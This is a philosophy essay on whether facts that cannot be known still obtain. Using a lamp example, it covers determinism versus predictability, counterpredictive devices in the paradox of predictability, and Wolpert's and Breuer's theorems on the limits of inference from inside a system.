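# Whether Unknowable Physical Facts Still Obtain

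## The step from "cannot be known" to "does not obtain"

An unknowable physical fact, if any exist, is a way some part of the physical world really is, although nobody can find out that it is that way. Whether there are such facts is an old question in metaphysics that modern logic and physics have made more precise. Mathematicians have proved that no single algorithm answers certain families of yes/no questions. Physicists hold that no signal outruns light, which prevents an observer from learning about some events, and they have found many ordinary systems in which a tiny error in measuring the present grows until it ruins any long-range forecast. These limits are epistemic, meaning they limit what some knower can know. The dispute is about ontology, meaning what exists and which facts there are, and in particular about whether an epistemic limit can show that there was no fact to know.

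Suppose somebody proves that nobody can know whether a lamp on a desk will be on at noon tomorrow. The argument from that proof to a conclusion about the lamp goes as follows.

1. Nobody can know whether the lamp will be on at noon tomorrow.
2. If a state of affairs obtains, somebody can know that it obtains.
3. So the lamp's being on at noon tomorrow does not obtain, and there is no such fact.

Line 1 is about knowers, and a theorem or an experiment might establish it. Line 3 is about a lamp, and it follows from line 1 only if we add line 2, which people who make the inference usually leave out. Philosophers call line 2 the knowability principle, and some defend it outright.

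The chemist Ilya Prigogine argued that physics must eliminate the notion of a trajectory, the exact path a system follows, from its account of chaotic systems. The physicist Bricmont quotes him in *Science of Chaos or Chaos in Science?* as reasoning that no measurement or computation ever arrives at one exact path. His conclusion follows only if a system cannot have an exact path that nobody could measure or compute. That premise is easy to overlook, but it is a philosophical thesis and not part of chaos theory. As Bricmont writes, "We can never infer indeterminism from our ignorance alone."

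The physicist Jaynes (1990), in *Probability Theory as Logic*, named the error the Mind Projection Fallacy and distinguished two forms of it. In one, people take a product of their own imagination for a real property of nature. In the other, they infer from "I do not know" that "nature is indeterminate", meaning that there is no fact either way. He objected partly that an experiment can fail to find a cause but cannot show that none exists. He pointed out that one could write a hundred computer programs, each following a strict rule, whose output would match the statistics of random events, and that someone who did not know the rule would have almost no chance of finding it by collecting more data. Jaynes's objection counts against the inference, but nature could still be indeterminate.

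### Obtaining, truth and knowledge

A state of affairs is a way things could be. The lamp's being on at noon tomorrow is one, and its being off is another. A state of affairs obtains when things are that way, and a fact is a state of affairs that obtains. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *States of Affairs* illustrates the distinction with two dice. They can fall in thirty-six ways, two of which add up to eleven, so the chance of an eleven is one in eighteen. That calculation counts all thirty-six ways, though the throw will turn only one of them into a fact. Hence the need for a word covering ways things could be, separate from the word for ways they are. (Usage varies. The philosopher David Armstrong reserved "states of affairs" for facts.)

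Truth belongs to statements and beliefs. The statement "the lamp is on at noon" is true if and only if the lamp's being on at noon obtains. This match between truth and obtaining is exact for lamps, but it may fail in odd cases. On some accounts, the true statement that Pegasus does not exist has no corresponding state of affairs, because there is no Pegasus to be part of one.

None of these definitions mentions a knower. Knowledge, however, requires truth, so a person who feels certain that the lamp is on when it is off has a false belief, not knowledge. Write K*p* for "somebody knows that *p*". Then K*p* implies *p*. The reverse, that *p* implies K*p*, is very hard to believe, since there are far too many trifling truths for people to have learned them all. Raleigh, in *What can we know about unanswerable questions?*, mentions the number of molecules in his left thumbnail. The knowability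 principle is the weaker claim that *p* implies that K*p* is possible. It may be true, but it needs its own argument because it does not follow from the meanings of "fact", "truth" and "knowledge".

The bad inference from "cannot be known" to "does not obtain" may owe some of its appeal to the reverse inference, which is harmless. When the lamp is off, nobody can know that it is on, because it isn't. The argument about tomorrow's lamp tries to reason in the other direction, from the lack of knowledge to the lack of a fact.

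### What "does not obtain" can mean

If someone says that the lamp's being on does not obtain, he could mean either that the lamp will be off or that there is no fact either way. The argument above supports only the second claim, which is more radical.

This is because line 1 is symmetrical. Raleigh separates being ignorant of the fact that *p*, which requires *p* to be true, from being ignorant whether *p*, which is knowing neither *p* nor its opposite. Line 1 concerns the second kind of ignorance, since nobody can know that the lamp will be on and nobody can know that it will be off. If line 3 meant that the lamp will be off, then its being off would obtain, and by the knowability principle somebody could know that it will be off, which line 1 rules out. The same reasoning excludes the lamp's being on. Anyone who accepts lines 1 and 2 therefore has to hold that it is neither a fact that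 the lamp will be on nor a fact that it will be off.

Anyone who is sure that a lamp must be either on or off can use the same steps to disprove the knowability principle, since given line 1, one of the two states obtains and nobody can know which. The argument therefore forces a choice between the principle and the assumption that there is a fact about the lamp, and line 1 does not determine which to give up.

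Some ordinary cases have no fact either way. If a dimmer leaves the filament glowing so faintly that the word "on" has no settled application, a person may reasonably say that the lamp is neither definitely on nor definitely off. But this is because the meaning of "on" is vague, and the light output is still definite. An open future, in which some matters are not yet settled, would be another case, and its defenders argue for it on grounds unrelated to anyone's ability to predict.

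### Who cannot know, when, and why

"Nobody can know" covers many situations, so it helps to ask who cannot know, when, and what prevents them.

| Question | Answer | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Who cannot know? | People | Whether an infrared lamp is glowing in a dark room, which a cheap sensor can detect |
| | Any physical device | The exact length of the lamp's cord, if it has one, to infinitely many decimals |
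| | Any possible mind | That the lamp is on and nobody ever knows it, since learning the first half would make the second half false |
| When? | In advance | How a coin will land, when the toss decides whether someone switches on the lamp |
| | Afterwards | Whether the lamp was on one noon thirty years ago, if the only witness died and left no record |
| | Ever | How many specks of dust lay on the shade at noon, if nobody counted before wiping it |
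| Why? | Practice | Whether a lamp is on in a windowless room whose key has gone missing |
| | Physical law | Whether the Sun is shining at this very minute, since its light takes about eight minutes to arrive |
| | Logic | Which forecast to show a lamp whose circuit does the opposite of any forecast it receives |

People often mistake a limit of practice for a limit in principle. Raleigh repeats a story from Charles Sanders Peirce about Auguste Comte, who declared that nobody could ever learn the chemical make-up of the stars. By Peirce's account, somebody had discovered it before Comte's book reached its readers. Nobody thinks the stars lacked a chemical make-up until then.

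The grading matters because lines 1 and 2 of the argument have to concern the same knowers at the same times. Suppose a theorem shows that no device inside the world can know in advance whether the lamp will be on at noon. This is consistent with the mild principle that somebody, at some time, can know whatever obtains, because a person can look at the lamp at noon. Line 3 therefore doesn't follow from the two together. To reach it from the theorem, one needs the much stronger principle that some device inside the world can know *in advance* whatever will obtain, and an ordinary coin toss makes that principle look doubtful.

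The weaker the limit on knowledge, the stronger the principle needed to get from "cannot be known" to "does not obtain". If the limit is only practical, the result is absurd, because losing the key to a windowless room would mean there was no longer a fact about whether the lamp inside is on. The inference is most plausible for truths that no possible mind could know, because it then needs only the weakest principle.

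### Determinism without prediction

Most of the limits people cite concern the future, and they invite a second confusion, between determinism and predictability. Determinism is the thesis that the complete state of the world at one time, together with the laws of nature, fixes its state at every other time. Predictability is the possibility that some specified knower works out a later state in advance. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causal Determinism* treats the two as logically unconnected where the knowers are humans or other finite agents. Bricmont says that determinism concerns how nature behaves, while predictability concerns what humans can observe, analyse and compute. His example is a clock in a locked drawer. Nobody can read it or say what it will show in an hour, but it would be strange to conclude that it no longer runs by its gears.

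The clock's unpredictability is accidental, but Bricmont also gives a rule that limits prediction more thoroughly and is easy to adapt to the lamp. Suppose a circuit holds a number between 0 and 1. Every hour it multiplies the number by ten and drops the whole-number part, so 0.3718… becomes 0.718…, then 0.18…. The lamp is on whenever the number is 0.5 or more. Each number determines the next, so the system is deterministic. But each step also moves the decimals one place to the left, so whether the lamp is on after *n* hours depends on decimal number *n* + 1 of the starting value. Someone who measures the starting value to ten decimals at noon today can forecast the lamp for nine hours. Forecasting its state at noon tomorrow requires the twenty-fifth decimal, and each further hour requires one more.

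This lamp has a definite state at noon tomorrow if the starting number has a twenty-fifth decimal. The Encyclopedia points out that this condition usually goes unmentioned, because accounts of determinism assume that the world's state is perfectly sharp. Not knowing the digit is no reason to deny that it exists, though there could be other reasons.

Prediction can also succeed without determinism. If an ordinary lamp has a one-in-a-million chance of failing overnight, "It will be on" is an excellent forecast even if no earlier state of the world determines whether the lamp will fail.

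Experts also confuse the two ideas. In a 1986 lecture marking three hundred years of Newton's *Principia*, the mathematician James Lighthill apologised on behalf of his profession for having misled the public. Caprara and Vulpiani (2016), in *Chaos and Stochastic Models in Physics*, quote the passage as an example. Lighthill begins with false generalisations about predictability, but a sentence later he retracts the *determinism* of systems that obey Newton's laws. Chaos had refuted only the generalisations about predictability.

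Observation may never settle whether determinism is true. Caprara and Vulpiani report an argument by the physicist Nico van Kampen about two imagined worlds. World A is not deterministic, while in world B every event copies, by strict rule, what happened in A a million years earlier. The inhabitants of both worlds have the same experiences, so they could not find out by observation which kind of world they live in. If van Kampen is right, a failure to predict is poor evidence against determinism, and successful predictions cannot prove it.

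### Laplace's intelligence and Popper's predictor

Much of the confusion goes back to a passage in Laplace's *Essay on probabilities*, which grew out of a lecture he gave in 1795. Laplace asks the reader to regard the present state of the universe as the effect of the one before and the cause of the one to come. He imagines an intelligence that grasps, at one instant, all the forces in nature and the situation of everything in it, and is "sufficiently vast to submit this data to analysis". A single formula would give it the motions of the largest bodies and the lightest atom. To this intelligence "nothing would be uncertain", and it would see the future just as it sees the past.

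Laplace's intelligence fails as a description of a forecaster. Laplace does not explain where it is, how it learns the position of every atom, or what it computes with. As *Strong Determinism* (2022) notes, in Newtonian physics it would also need the velocities of things, which he leaves out. These gaps do not matter if the intelligence is a way of picturing how the whole present and the laws together logically imply the future. In *Determinism and the Paradox of Predictability*, Rummens and Cuypers (2009) distinguish external from embedded predictability. External predictability is what a godlike observer outside the universe, such as Laplace's intelligence, would have, given perfect knowledge of the universe's initial state and laws. They take it to follow from determinism. Embedded predictability would belong to a part of the universe that could forecast all the rest, and they argue that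 even a deterministic universe lacks it.

Not everyone reads Laplace this way. Romero (2011), in *Philosophical problems of space-time theories*, traces the confusion of determinism with predictability to this passage, and according to *Causality, determinism and predictability* (2026), Laplace held that *we* should in theory be able to predict the future with complete certainty. The lines that follow the passage are strong evidence against that "we". Laplace writes that the human mind will always remain "infinitely removed" from the intelligence he describes. He adds that the path of a single molecule of air is as certain as a planet's orbit, and that the only difference between them comes from our ignorance. Bricmont explains that Laplace stated determinism in a book on probabilities because he saw probability as the way to reason when knowledge is incomplete, as he assumed it always would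 be. Romero has a point about the wording, though, because Laplace expressed a claim about the world by describing what somebody would know, and readers have been mistaking it for a claim about knowledge ever since.

Karl Popper deliberately defined determinism in terms of prediction. If what he called "scientific" determinism is true, a forecaster can work out any later condition of an isolated physical system to any desired precision, "even from within the system". *Randomness in Quantum Mechanics* (2016) prints this definition directly after Laplace's passage. Unlike Laplace's predictor, Popper's is a physical part of the world it predicts. Caprara and Vulpiani conclude that he simply confused determinism with prediction. That is a little unfair, since Rummens and Cuypers find him drawing much the same line between metaphysical determinism and scientific predictability as early as 1950.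 According to *Versions of Determinism* (2022), he wanted to turn an untestable doctrine into one that could fail a test, and he then claimed to have refuted it.

If the refutation works, he refuted the combined claim that the world's present state and laws fix its future and that a predictor inside the world can work that future out. This conjunction is false if either half is false. So if no embedded predictor can say whether the lamp will be on at noon tomorrow, "scientific" determinism is false, but the laws may still have fixed the lamp's state. *Versions of Determinism* reaches a similar conclusion by arguing that one can make a metaphysical picture testable by adding to it in many different ways, so disproving one enlarged version does not disprove the others.

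According to *Karl R. Popper's Refutation of Scientific Determinism* (1999), Popper also argued, more modestly, that the deterministic look of a theory such as Newton's does not entitle anyone to infer that the world itself is deterministic. This argument requires less than the inference about the lamp because it does not need the knowability principle. It would take away a reason for believing that tomorrow's noon is already fixed.

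## Predictions revealed to the system they are about

Popper put his predictor inside the world, where its forecasts are physical events that other things can react to. Philosophers have used this idea to construct the paradox of predictability, in which a very simple machine makes a forecaster's prediction false even though the forecaster knows everything relevant about the machine.

Suppose a lamp is controlled by a switch with a keypad and two positions, 0 for off and 1 for on. At 11:59 a forecaster types in its prediction of the switch's position at noon, and at noon a circuit moves the switch to the other position. Typing 0 therefore turns the lamp on, and typing 1 turns it off. Philosophers call this a counterpredictive device. A hobbyist could build one from a relay and a battery, and every step in its operation follows a strict rule. Suppose also that the forecaster knows the laws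 of nature and the complete state of the world at eleven o'clock, including the wiring of the switch, and never miscalculates.

If *x* is the number typed and *f*(*x*) is the position at noon, the wiring makes *f*(*x*) = 1 − *x*. A typed forecast is correct only if *x* = *f*(*x*), which makes *x* a fixed point of *f*, a number the function leaves unchanged. The only solution to *x* = 1 − *x* is ½, and the switch has no such position. Typing 0 produces 1 and typing 1 produces 0, so neither forecast is correct. More knowledge would not help, because the calculation does not depend on how much the forecaster knows.

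A forecaster that tries to reason its way to an answer alternates between 0 and 1, because each answer would send the switch to the other. Rummens and Cuypers add a default rule, under which the forecaster types 0 if it hasn't settled on an answer in time. The lamp is then on at noon, and anyone who knows the rule and the wiring can predict this in advance, as long as they keep away from the keypad. Even the forecaster can know it, and can hold the correct answer, 1, in its memory while it types 0. It cannot type the correct answer, because typing 1 would turn the lamp off.

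Rummens and Cuypers explain the difference between the forecaster and the silent onlooker by counting equations. If *S* is the world's state at eleven o'clock, the laws fix the number typed, *x* = *g*(*S*), and the lamp's position, *y* = *h*(*S*). An onlooker outside the system who predicts *z* needs only *z* = *y*, and there is always such a *z*. The forecaster at the keypad needs *x* = *y*, a third condition on two quantities that the first two equations already fix, so whether it holds depends on the wiring. No switch can do the opposite of what the silent onlooker correctly predicts, because it would have to end up in a position other than the one it ends up in.

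### From Popper to a race between calculators

Popper argued in 1950 that no physical predictor can foresee the whole of its own future. One of his arguments used Gödel's theorem that any consistent system of arithmetic of a certain kind leaves some statements undecided. Popper suggested that a computer could not predict whether it would later be able to answer a question of this sort about itself. Rummens and Cuypers reply that one could build a better computer that responds to mathematical questions with an error message, which would be easy to predict. According to Takács's *One Approach to the Necessary Conditions of Free Will* (2025), Popper concluded that the universe as a whole is indeterministic, and that even classical mechanics has an indeterminacy much like that of quantum mechanics. This conclusion infers a claim about the world from a limit on prediction, and the inference still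 needs the missing premise.

The contrary chooser comes from Scriven's *An Essential Unpredictability in Human Behavior* (1965). In his version, the chooser works out the prediction herself instead of being told it. She has to choose among several options and cares more about proving the predictor wrong than about which option she gets. She has all the predictor's information and enough time to work out what it implies. Suppose it correctly implies that she will choose option A. The predictor infers A, she works out that the predictor has done so, and she chooses B, which contradicts the supposition. Scriven concludes that the information must either contain a mistake or imply no prediction.

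Rummens and Cuypers accept that the predictor cannot predict her choice, but they reject this last step. Information can logically imply something that nobody has deduced, and the chooser has something to copy and defy only once somebody deduces it. A complete and correct description of the world at eleven o'clock, together with the laws, does imply that the lamp will be on at noon.

To the objection that something must cause the choice, Scriven replies that something does, in so far as determinism is true, but that we cannot know its effect in advance. We could know it later, he adds, and "this capacity for explanation is what I take determinism to mean". He concludes that determinism is either false or does not imply predictability in principle, and he rejects the implication. He also compares the result to Gödel's. More knowledge about the chooser makes some new predictions possible, but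 once she has that knowledge too, there will be other predictions nobody can make.

An early reply, Lewis and Richardson's *Scriven on Human Unpredictability* (1966), concerns time. The predictor has to work out what the chooser will calculate, and she has to work out what the predictor will calculate. How long each needs depends on how much the other does, so one cannot simply assume that both finish. On this view, whoever calculates faster wins. The objection is a good one against Scriven's version, but it doesn't affect the switch, which calculates nothing about its forecaster. The forecaster must commit to a prediction at 11:59, and the circuit needs only a fraction of a second to respond, so a faster forecaster would still be wrong.

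Scriven also discusses the economist Herbert Simon's proof that a pollster can sometimes announce the exact result of an election even though the announcement changes how people vote. Suppose a candidate's share of the vote will be 70 per cent minus a quarter of whatever share the pollster announces. If the pollster announces 70, she gets 52.5. If the pollster announces 56, she gets 56. Such a forecast exists whenever the result depends continuously on the announcement, because a continuous function from the range 0 to 100 into itself always has a fixed point, where the output equals the input. Similarly, if we replace the lamp's switch with a dimmer that takes any brightness from 0 to 1 and keep the rule 1 − *x*, then "one half" is a correct announcement.

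Scriven's objection to Simon is that voters may not react smoothly. Suppose the candidate gets 45 per cent if the poll shows her at 50 or above, because some supporters decide she doesn't need them, and 55 per cent otherwise. Then every possible announcement is wrong. Voters who react this way could be just as deterministic as voters who react smoothly. Whether a correct announcement exists depends on how voters react to it, so the lack of one cannot be a sign that the outcome is open.

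### Why nobody can be the perfect forecaster

If a forecaster with complete knowledge and a contrary switch are each possible, it seems odd that they cannot both work properly when put together. Philosophers who write on the paradox disagree about how much explanation this needs.

Garrett and Joaquin (2021), in *Ismael on the Paradox of Predictability*, think the paradox takes very little to explain. In their example, a speaker claims to predict correctly that you will have eggs tomorrow and adds that, because you heard this, you will choose not to. We can see what is wrong with this claim without a theory of physics. A forecast can be correct, it can reach the switch, and the switch can work as designed. Any two of these can happen together, but not all three. They add that the puzzle does not depend on determinism, since a being that calculates nothing and simply receives news from the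 future faces the same difficulty if it tells the switch what it has learned.

In *Determinism, Counterpredictive Devices, and the Impossibility of Laplacean Intelligences*, Ismael (2019) considers a natural oracle, a part of the world that can predict everything to come from what it knows of the past. If determinism guaranteed that such an oracle could exist, one could use it to feed information about the future into a machine built to prevent that future. She compares this to a rocket, described by the philosopher John Earman, that fires a probe into its own past unless it has already detected the probe's arrival, and so fires the probe if and only if it doesn't.

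Her answer is that determinism does not guarantee that an oracle exists. In Newton's physics, a list of past events implies what happens next only if we add that the list is complete, because a body missing from it might exert a force that changes the outcome. An observer inside the world could collect facts forever without learning that the list is complete. The obstacle is easier to picture in special relativity, where nothing travels faster than light. A pulse of light that sets out at 11:59 from nine million kilometres away reaches the switch about thirty seconds later, in time to interfere with it at noon. The forecaster at the keypad cannot know about the pulse when it types. Something the forecaster cannot yet know about could affect any event even slightly in the future.

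Ismael therefore distinguishes several theses called determinism. Laplacean determinism is the ordinary thesis that one complete slice of time fixes the future. Causal determinism is the thesis that earlier events necessitate every event. She argues that classical physics, with or without special relativity, satisfies the first but not the second. She also resists saying that the distant pulse has "already" set out and only the news of it is late, because relativity gives no objective order to events that far apart. But this is a claim about what counts as past for the forecaster, and she keeps Laplacean determinism, so the complete slice still fixes the state of the lamp.

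The light-speed argument explains why no forecaster can be infallible about everything, but the typed forecast fails for a different reason, which Ismael calls interference. Interference occurs when the fact being forecast depends on the act of representing it. To simulate the switch, the forecaster needs to know the input, but the input is the result of its own simulation. The onlooker's prediction at breakfast doesn't affect the circuit because it never reaches it, and it is as safe as most predictions because nobody expects a stray pulse. Ismael notes that interference is negligible when someone predicts how lower temperatures will affect the tides in New Zealand, and severe when someone predicts what other people will do and they find out.

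Dorst, in *Laws, Melodies, and the Paradox of Predictability* (2022), objects that Ismael's argument shows only what a forecaster cannot *know*, while the problem arises even if the forecaster only guesses. Suppose Avi writes down a guess about the laws and the complete state of the universe at some past moment. Her colleague Trey threatens to calculate what her guess implies about a contrary device and to feed the result into it. If he does this, his calculation is correct, and the device works, then Avi's guess was wrong, and it would have been wrong whatever she had written. But the past state of the universe is already settled, so what prevents her from guessing it correctly?

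Dorst answers that the laws do not yet exist when the device makes its guess. On a Humean view, the laws are a summary of everything that ever happens. That includes the device's output, so its guess about the laws helps determine what they are. Ismael proposed this solution in 2016 but later gave it up. Dorst concedes that it works only if the future does not yet exist, a view that appears to conflict with relativity.

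This argument does move from a limit on what someone can know to the absence of a fact, in this case a present fact about what the laws are. It explicitly relies on the extra premise that we should prefer an account on which something explains Avi's failure to one on which her success is merely logically impossible. But determinism already offers some explanation without the Humean view. If the past state and the laws fix everything, they also fix what Avi guesses, so she could have guessed differently under the same laws only if the past had been different too. Each possible guess therefore belongs to a different history, and within each history Trey's wiring ensures that the guess is wrong. This may not remove all the strangeness, but what remains is a weak reason to deny that the future exists.

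Other writers trace the paradox to computation. Richard Boyd suggested in 1972 that the function from the world's present state to a later one might be uncomputable. Dorst points out that this cannot explain the paradox, which also arises when the laws are easy to compute. Victor Gijsbers, as reported by Takács, argues that the paradox has the same structure as Turing's proof that no program can determine, for every program, whether it will eventually stop. On his account, it does not matter whether the predictor is a physical part of the world, because a device that can run the predictor's procedure can defeat the predictor without being told the prediction.

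Rummens has replied that nothing is undecidable in many versions of the paradox, including the switch with the default rule, whose behavior is easy to work out. Syrakos (2024), in *Free will and the paradox of predictability*, adds that Turing's result concerns what a program will do over an unlimited time, whereas the paradox concerns an event at a known time. Both points seem right about the switch. Gijsbers's version is an obstacle to a different kind of forecaster, one who relies on keeping quiet while the device copies its reasoning.

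### Whether the switch refutes determinism

Takács and Syrakos draw opposite conclusions from almost the same machine. Takács argues roughly as follows.

1. If scientific determinism is true, a predictor inside the world could in principle calculate every event in advance.
2. A device that reverses any forecast it receives is possible.
3. A predictor that has to give such a device its forecast will get the outcome wrong.
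4. So scientific determinism is false, and indeed contradicts itself.

Syrakos argues for the other side.

1. Determinism says that the state of the world at one time, with the laws, fixes its state at every later time.
2. The forecaster fails because the laws rule out both of the combinations that would count as success: a typed 0 with the lamp off, and a typed 1 with the lamp on.
3. A failure that follows from the laws is no evidence that the laws leave the outcome open.
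4. So the paradox shows nothing about determinism.

Syrakos's main example is a row of five dominoes and a heavy block that can go in either of two slots. In one slot the block props up the last domino, and in the other it leaves the domino room to fall. The forecaster must indicate "it will fall" by putting the block in the slot that props the domino up, and "it will stand" by putting it in the other. Syrakos then restates the task without mentioning prediction. The forecaster has to arrange either that the block props up the domino and the domino falls, or that the block is out of the way and the domino stands. That task is impossible, and nobody would take its impossibility as evidence against determinism. He makes the same point with algebra. The equation *x* − 1 = 0 has the solution 1. If someone must give her answer *p* by changing the equation to *x* − 1 = *p*, and *p* must equal *x*,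 she has to solve *x* − 1 = *x*, which has no solution.

Takács starts from Popper's "scientific" determinism, granting that it is much stronger than determinism itself, while Syrakos starts from the ordinary definition of determinism. Several writers on the paradox differ in the same way.

| Author | What determinism requires | Does the switch contradict it? |
|---|---|---|
| Takács, following Popper | A predictor inside the world could calculate every event in advance | Yes, if the predictor must be able to announce its results |
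| Scriven | Exact laws govern every event, so that we could explain it afterwards | No |
| Ismael, on Laplacean determinism | The state across one complete slice of time fixes the future | No |
| Syrakos | Any earlier state, with the laws, fixes every later state | No |

Even on Takács's definition, "contradicts itself" is too strong, because the contradiction also depends on premise 2, which is a fact about what people can build. Scientific determinism could still hold in a universe too simple to contain such a device. Premise 3 is also too narrow to support the conclusion, since a predictor that does not reveal its prediction to the switch may predict correctly.

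Takács anticipates this and argues that a predictor can't avoid knowing its own forecast. Suppose Peter's computer calculates his next decision from a complete description of his brain and shows him the result. Reading it changes his brain, so the calculation no longer describes the brain that makes the decision. The forecast is therefore not guaranteed to be correct, but a changed brain can still reach the same decision. If the screen shows that he will order tea, he may read it and still order tea, and the forecast is then a fixed point. Self-prediction must fail only if Peter, like the switch, is bound to do the opposite of what is forecast.

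Syrakos overstates his case in the other direction. He says the paradox has no bearing on the predictability of deterministic systems, which is true of prediction by outside observers. But in the same paper he argues that no computer can predict its own complete state, even if it isn't wired to contradict predictions. If it simulated itself at twice real time, its state after five seconds would represent its state at ten, which would represent its state at twenty, and so on, so its finite memory would have to hold an endless series of states. He therefore accepts that a deterministic world can contain systems that some parts of that world cannot predict. He has shown that determinism in his sense survives, but Takács has not argued otherwise.

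Neither result gives any reason to doubt that the lamp reaches a definite state. With the default rule in place, nobody can correctly tell the switch beforehand where it will be at noon, but at noon it is at 1. That fact is knowable, since the onlooker knew it at breakfast and anyone can look at the lamp. To conclude that there was no fact about noon until noon came, one would have to assume that somebody could always correctly tell a system what will be true of it.

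According to Rummens and Cuypers, the neuroscientist Donald MacKay counted a prediction as true only if it would remain true whether or not the person concerned heard and believed it, and he inferred that no prediction of a human choice is either true or false. Peter Landsberg and D. A. Evans, who had pointed out in 1970 that an ordinary computer can do the opposite of what is predicted just as a person can, answered in 1972 that this notion of truth assumes what MacKay wanted to prove. It also gives strange results outside the argument about free will, since "Ann won't hear about the party before Saturday" may be true even though telling her so on Friday would make it false.

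## Limits on measuring and inferring from inside the world

The contrary switch makes a forecast wrong because the forecast reaches the switch and moves it. Several other theorems don't need any such connection. They rely only on the fact that anyone who measures, predicts or remembers something is part of the world, so reaching an answer is itself an event in the world's history.

### Wolpert's inference devices

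In *Physical limits of inference*, the physicist Wolpert (2007) looked for what all such people and instruments have in common. He starts with a set U of possible histories, each a complete course of events across all of space and time that the laws of physics allow. Each history *u* in U settles whether the lamp is on at noon, so the lamp's state at noon is a function on U, with one value, on or off, for each *u*. Wolpert treats every physical quantity as a function on U.

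A device is a pair of functions (X, Y) on U. X(*u*) is the device's set-up in history *u*, which covers its data, its configuration and the question it has to answer. Y(*u*) is its answer, yes or no, and each answer occurs in at least one history. How the device gets from set-up to answer does not matter. An astronomer with a telescope, a weather computer and a person looking something up in a diary are all devices. The answer may come before or after the event it concerns.

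A device *infers* a quantity Γ if, for every value γ that Γ can take, there is a set-up *x* that guarantees a correct answer to the question "Is Γ equal to γ?". This means that in every history with X(*u*) = *x*, the answer Y(*u*) is yes when Γ(*u*) = γ and no otherwise. To infer the state of a lamp, a device needs one set-up that guarantees a correct answer to "Is it on?" and another that does the same for "Is it off?". Wolpert (2017) points out in a later review, *Constraints on physical reality arising from a formalization of knowledge*, that a device passes this test even if it gets the right answer by accident.

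Suppose the world has only four possible histories, *a* to *d*, and contains two lamps and two devices.

| History | Device 1: set-up | Device 1: answer | Lamp A at noon | Lamp B at noon | Device 2: set-up | Device 2: answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| *a* | 1 | yes | on | off | 1 | yes |
| *b* | 1 | no | off | on | 2 | yes |
| *c* | 2 | yes | off | off | 2 | no |
| *d* | 2 | no | on | on | 1 | no |

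Device 1 infers the state of lamp A. In histories *a* and *b*, it has set-up 1 and correctly answers "Is lamp A on?" In histories *c* and *d*, it has set-up 2 and correctly answers "Is lamp A off?"

Lamp B is on exactly when device 1 answers no. To infer whether the lamp is on, device 1 needs a set-up that guarantees a correct answer to "Is lamp B on?". Set-up 1 fails in history *a* and set-up 2 fails in history *c*, because in both cases the answer is yes and the lamp is off. Device 1 therefore does not infer whether lamp B is on.

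This does not depend on there being only four histories. For any device, let Y(*u*) be its answer in history *u*, with 1 for yes and −1 for no, and let N(*u*) = −Y(*u*). To answer "Is N equal to 1?" correctly, the device would need a set-up for which Y(*u*) = N(*u*) in every history that has it. That is impossible, because neither 1 nor −1 equals its own negative. So every device fails to infer at least one quantity.

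N can be hard to recognise. Wolpert imagines a computer in a deterministic classical universe. He takes all the states of the universe in which the computer shows yes at eleven o'clock and uses the laws to work out the corresponding states at noon. The computer is then asked to show, at eleven, its answer to the question "Will the universe at noon be in a state outside this collection?" The right answer is yes if and only if the computer shows no at eleven, so whatever it shows is wrong, even though the question appears to be about noon. Wolpert notes that an earlier start, unlimited computing power or a program that already contained the correct answer would not help.

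The device is always right about "Is N equal to −1?", because N is −1 exactly when its answer is yes. It fails only on the other question about N, so ignorance is a poor description of the failure. Similarly, the forecaster at the keypad could remember the correct digit without being able to type it. Wolpert later defined a kind of knowledge that requires inference, and by that definition a device never knows its own answer. He grants that the definition differs from the ordinary meaning of "know".

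Every device misses some quantity, but it doesn't follow that there is one quantity every device misses. Device 2 infers lamp B because with set-up 2 it correctly answers "Is lamp B on?" in histories *b* and *c*, and with set-up 1 it correctly answers "Is lamp B off?" in *a* and *d*. Wolpert proves that for any quantity with three or more possible values, there is a device that infers it, although a device here is only a pair of functions and may not correspond to a machine anyone could build.

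Wolpert argues that the theorem also applies to a set of devices with an overseer who picks the right one for each question, because the overseer and devices together form a single device. But the theorem then concerns the one verdict that the group as a whole issues, and it does not rule out a member knowing what that verdict will be.

### Two devices that try to infer each other

Wolpert's second theorem states that no two distinguishable devices can infer each other's answers. He calls two devices distinguishable if, for any set-up of the first and any set-up of the second, some history contains both. The devices in the table meet this condition, since each of the four combinations of set-ups occurs once.

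To prove it, suppose that Alice and Bob are two such devices, and each infers the other. Alice has a set-up that guarantees a correct answer to "Is Bob's answer yes?", so with that set-up her answer always matches his. Bob has a set-up that guarantees a correct answer to "Is Alice's answer no?", so with that set-up his answer is always the opposite of hers. Because their set-ups are independent, some history contains both. In that history their answers would have to be both the same and opposite, which is impossible.

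In the table, device 2 infers device 1's answer, because it infers lamp B and lamp B is on exactly when device 1 answers no. The theorem implies that device 1 cannot infer device 2's answer. The rows confirm this, since under each of device 1's set-ups the two answers agree in one history and differ in the other. The theorem requires the two set-ups to be independent. Wolpert notes that two devices can infer each other if the set-up of one restricts the set-up of the other.

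Both theorems concern guaranteed correctness, and the second imposes almost no limit when answers need only be probably right. Wolpert assigns probabilities to the histories and measures accuracy on a scale where 1 means always right and 0 means no better than a coin toss. Two distinguishable devices can then each infer the other with accuracy arbitrarily close to 1, provided problematic combinations of set-ups are rare enough. If the set-ups are statistically independent, there is again a firm limit. When each device has two set-ups and uses each half the time, the product of the two accuracies is at most ¼. The devices reach that bound if, for example, each always answers one of its two possible questions about its counterpart correctly and guesses on the other question.

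Wolpert holds that Laplace was wrong "in a limited sense", because even a universe that worked like a giant clock could not contain an intellect that reliably predicted its future. This result covers only predictors inside the world, so it doesn't rule out the outside intelligence that Laplace pictured. Wolpert also calls the first theorem a non-quantum "uncertainty principle", since it rules out an infallible general-purpose instrument for observing or recording as well as for predicting.

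Wolpert suggests that a device has "free will", in a limited sense, if the other devices do not restrict its set-up. By his second theorem, a world can contain at most one device that has free will and can also predict all the others with certainty. He also defines a stronger kind of inference, in which one device can bring about any set-up of another and answer correctly about the result, and he proves that no two devices can do this to each other. Somewhat tongue in cheek, he proposes calling the combined result the "monotheism theorem".

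The cosmologist John Barrow wondered whether physical reality contains only computable patterns. Wolpert answers that if "computable" means that a real computer could work them out, the theorems show that it does not. That answer makes sense only if reality contains patterns that such computers miss, and Wolpert never concludes that the quantities a device misses have no values.

### Observers who are part of what they measure

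Wolpert's devices have to answer questions correctly, whereas Breuer (1995), in *The Impossibility of Accurate State Self-Measurements*, asked which states of a larger system an observer inside it can tell apart. He proved that no such observer can distinguish all the system's present states, whether the system is classical or quantum and whether it evolves deterministically or at random.

The proof is based on counting states. Suppose a room contains a lamp, which is on or off, and an observer, modeled as a notebook containing one word, "on" or "off". The room has four possible states and the notebook has two. What the observer can tell about the room at any moment depends only on the word in the notebook at that moment. Each word is compatible with two states of the room, which the observer cannot tell apart.

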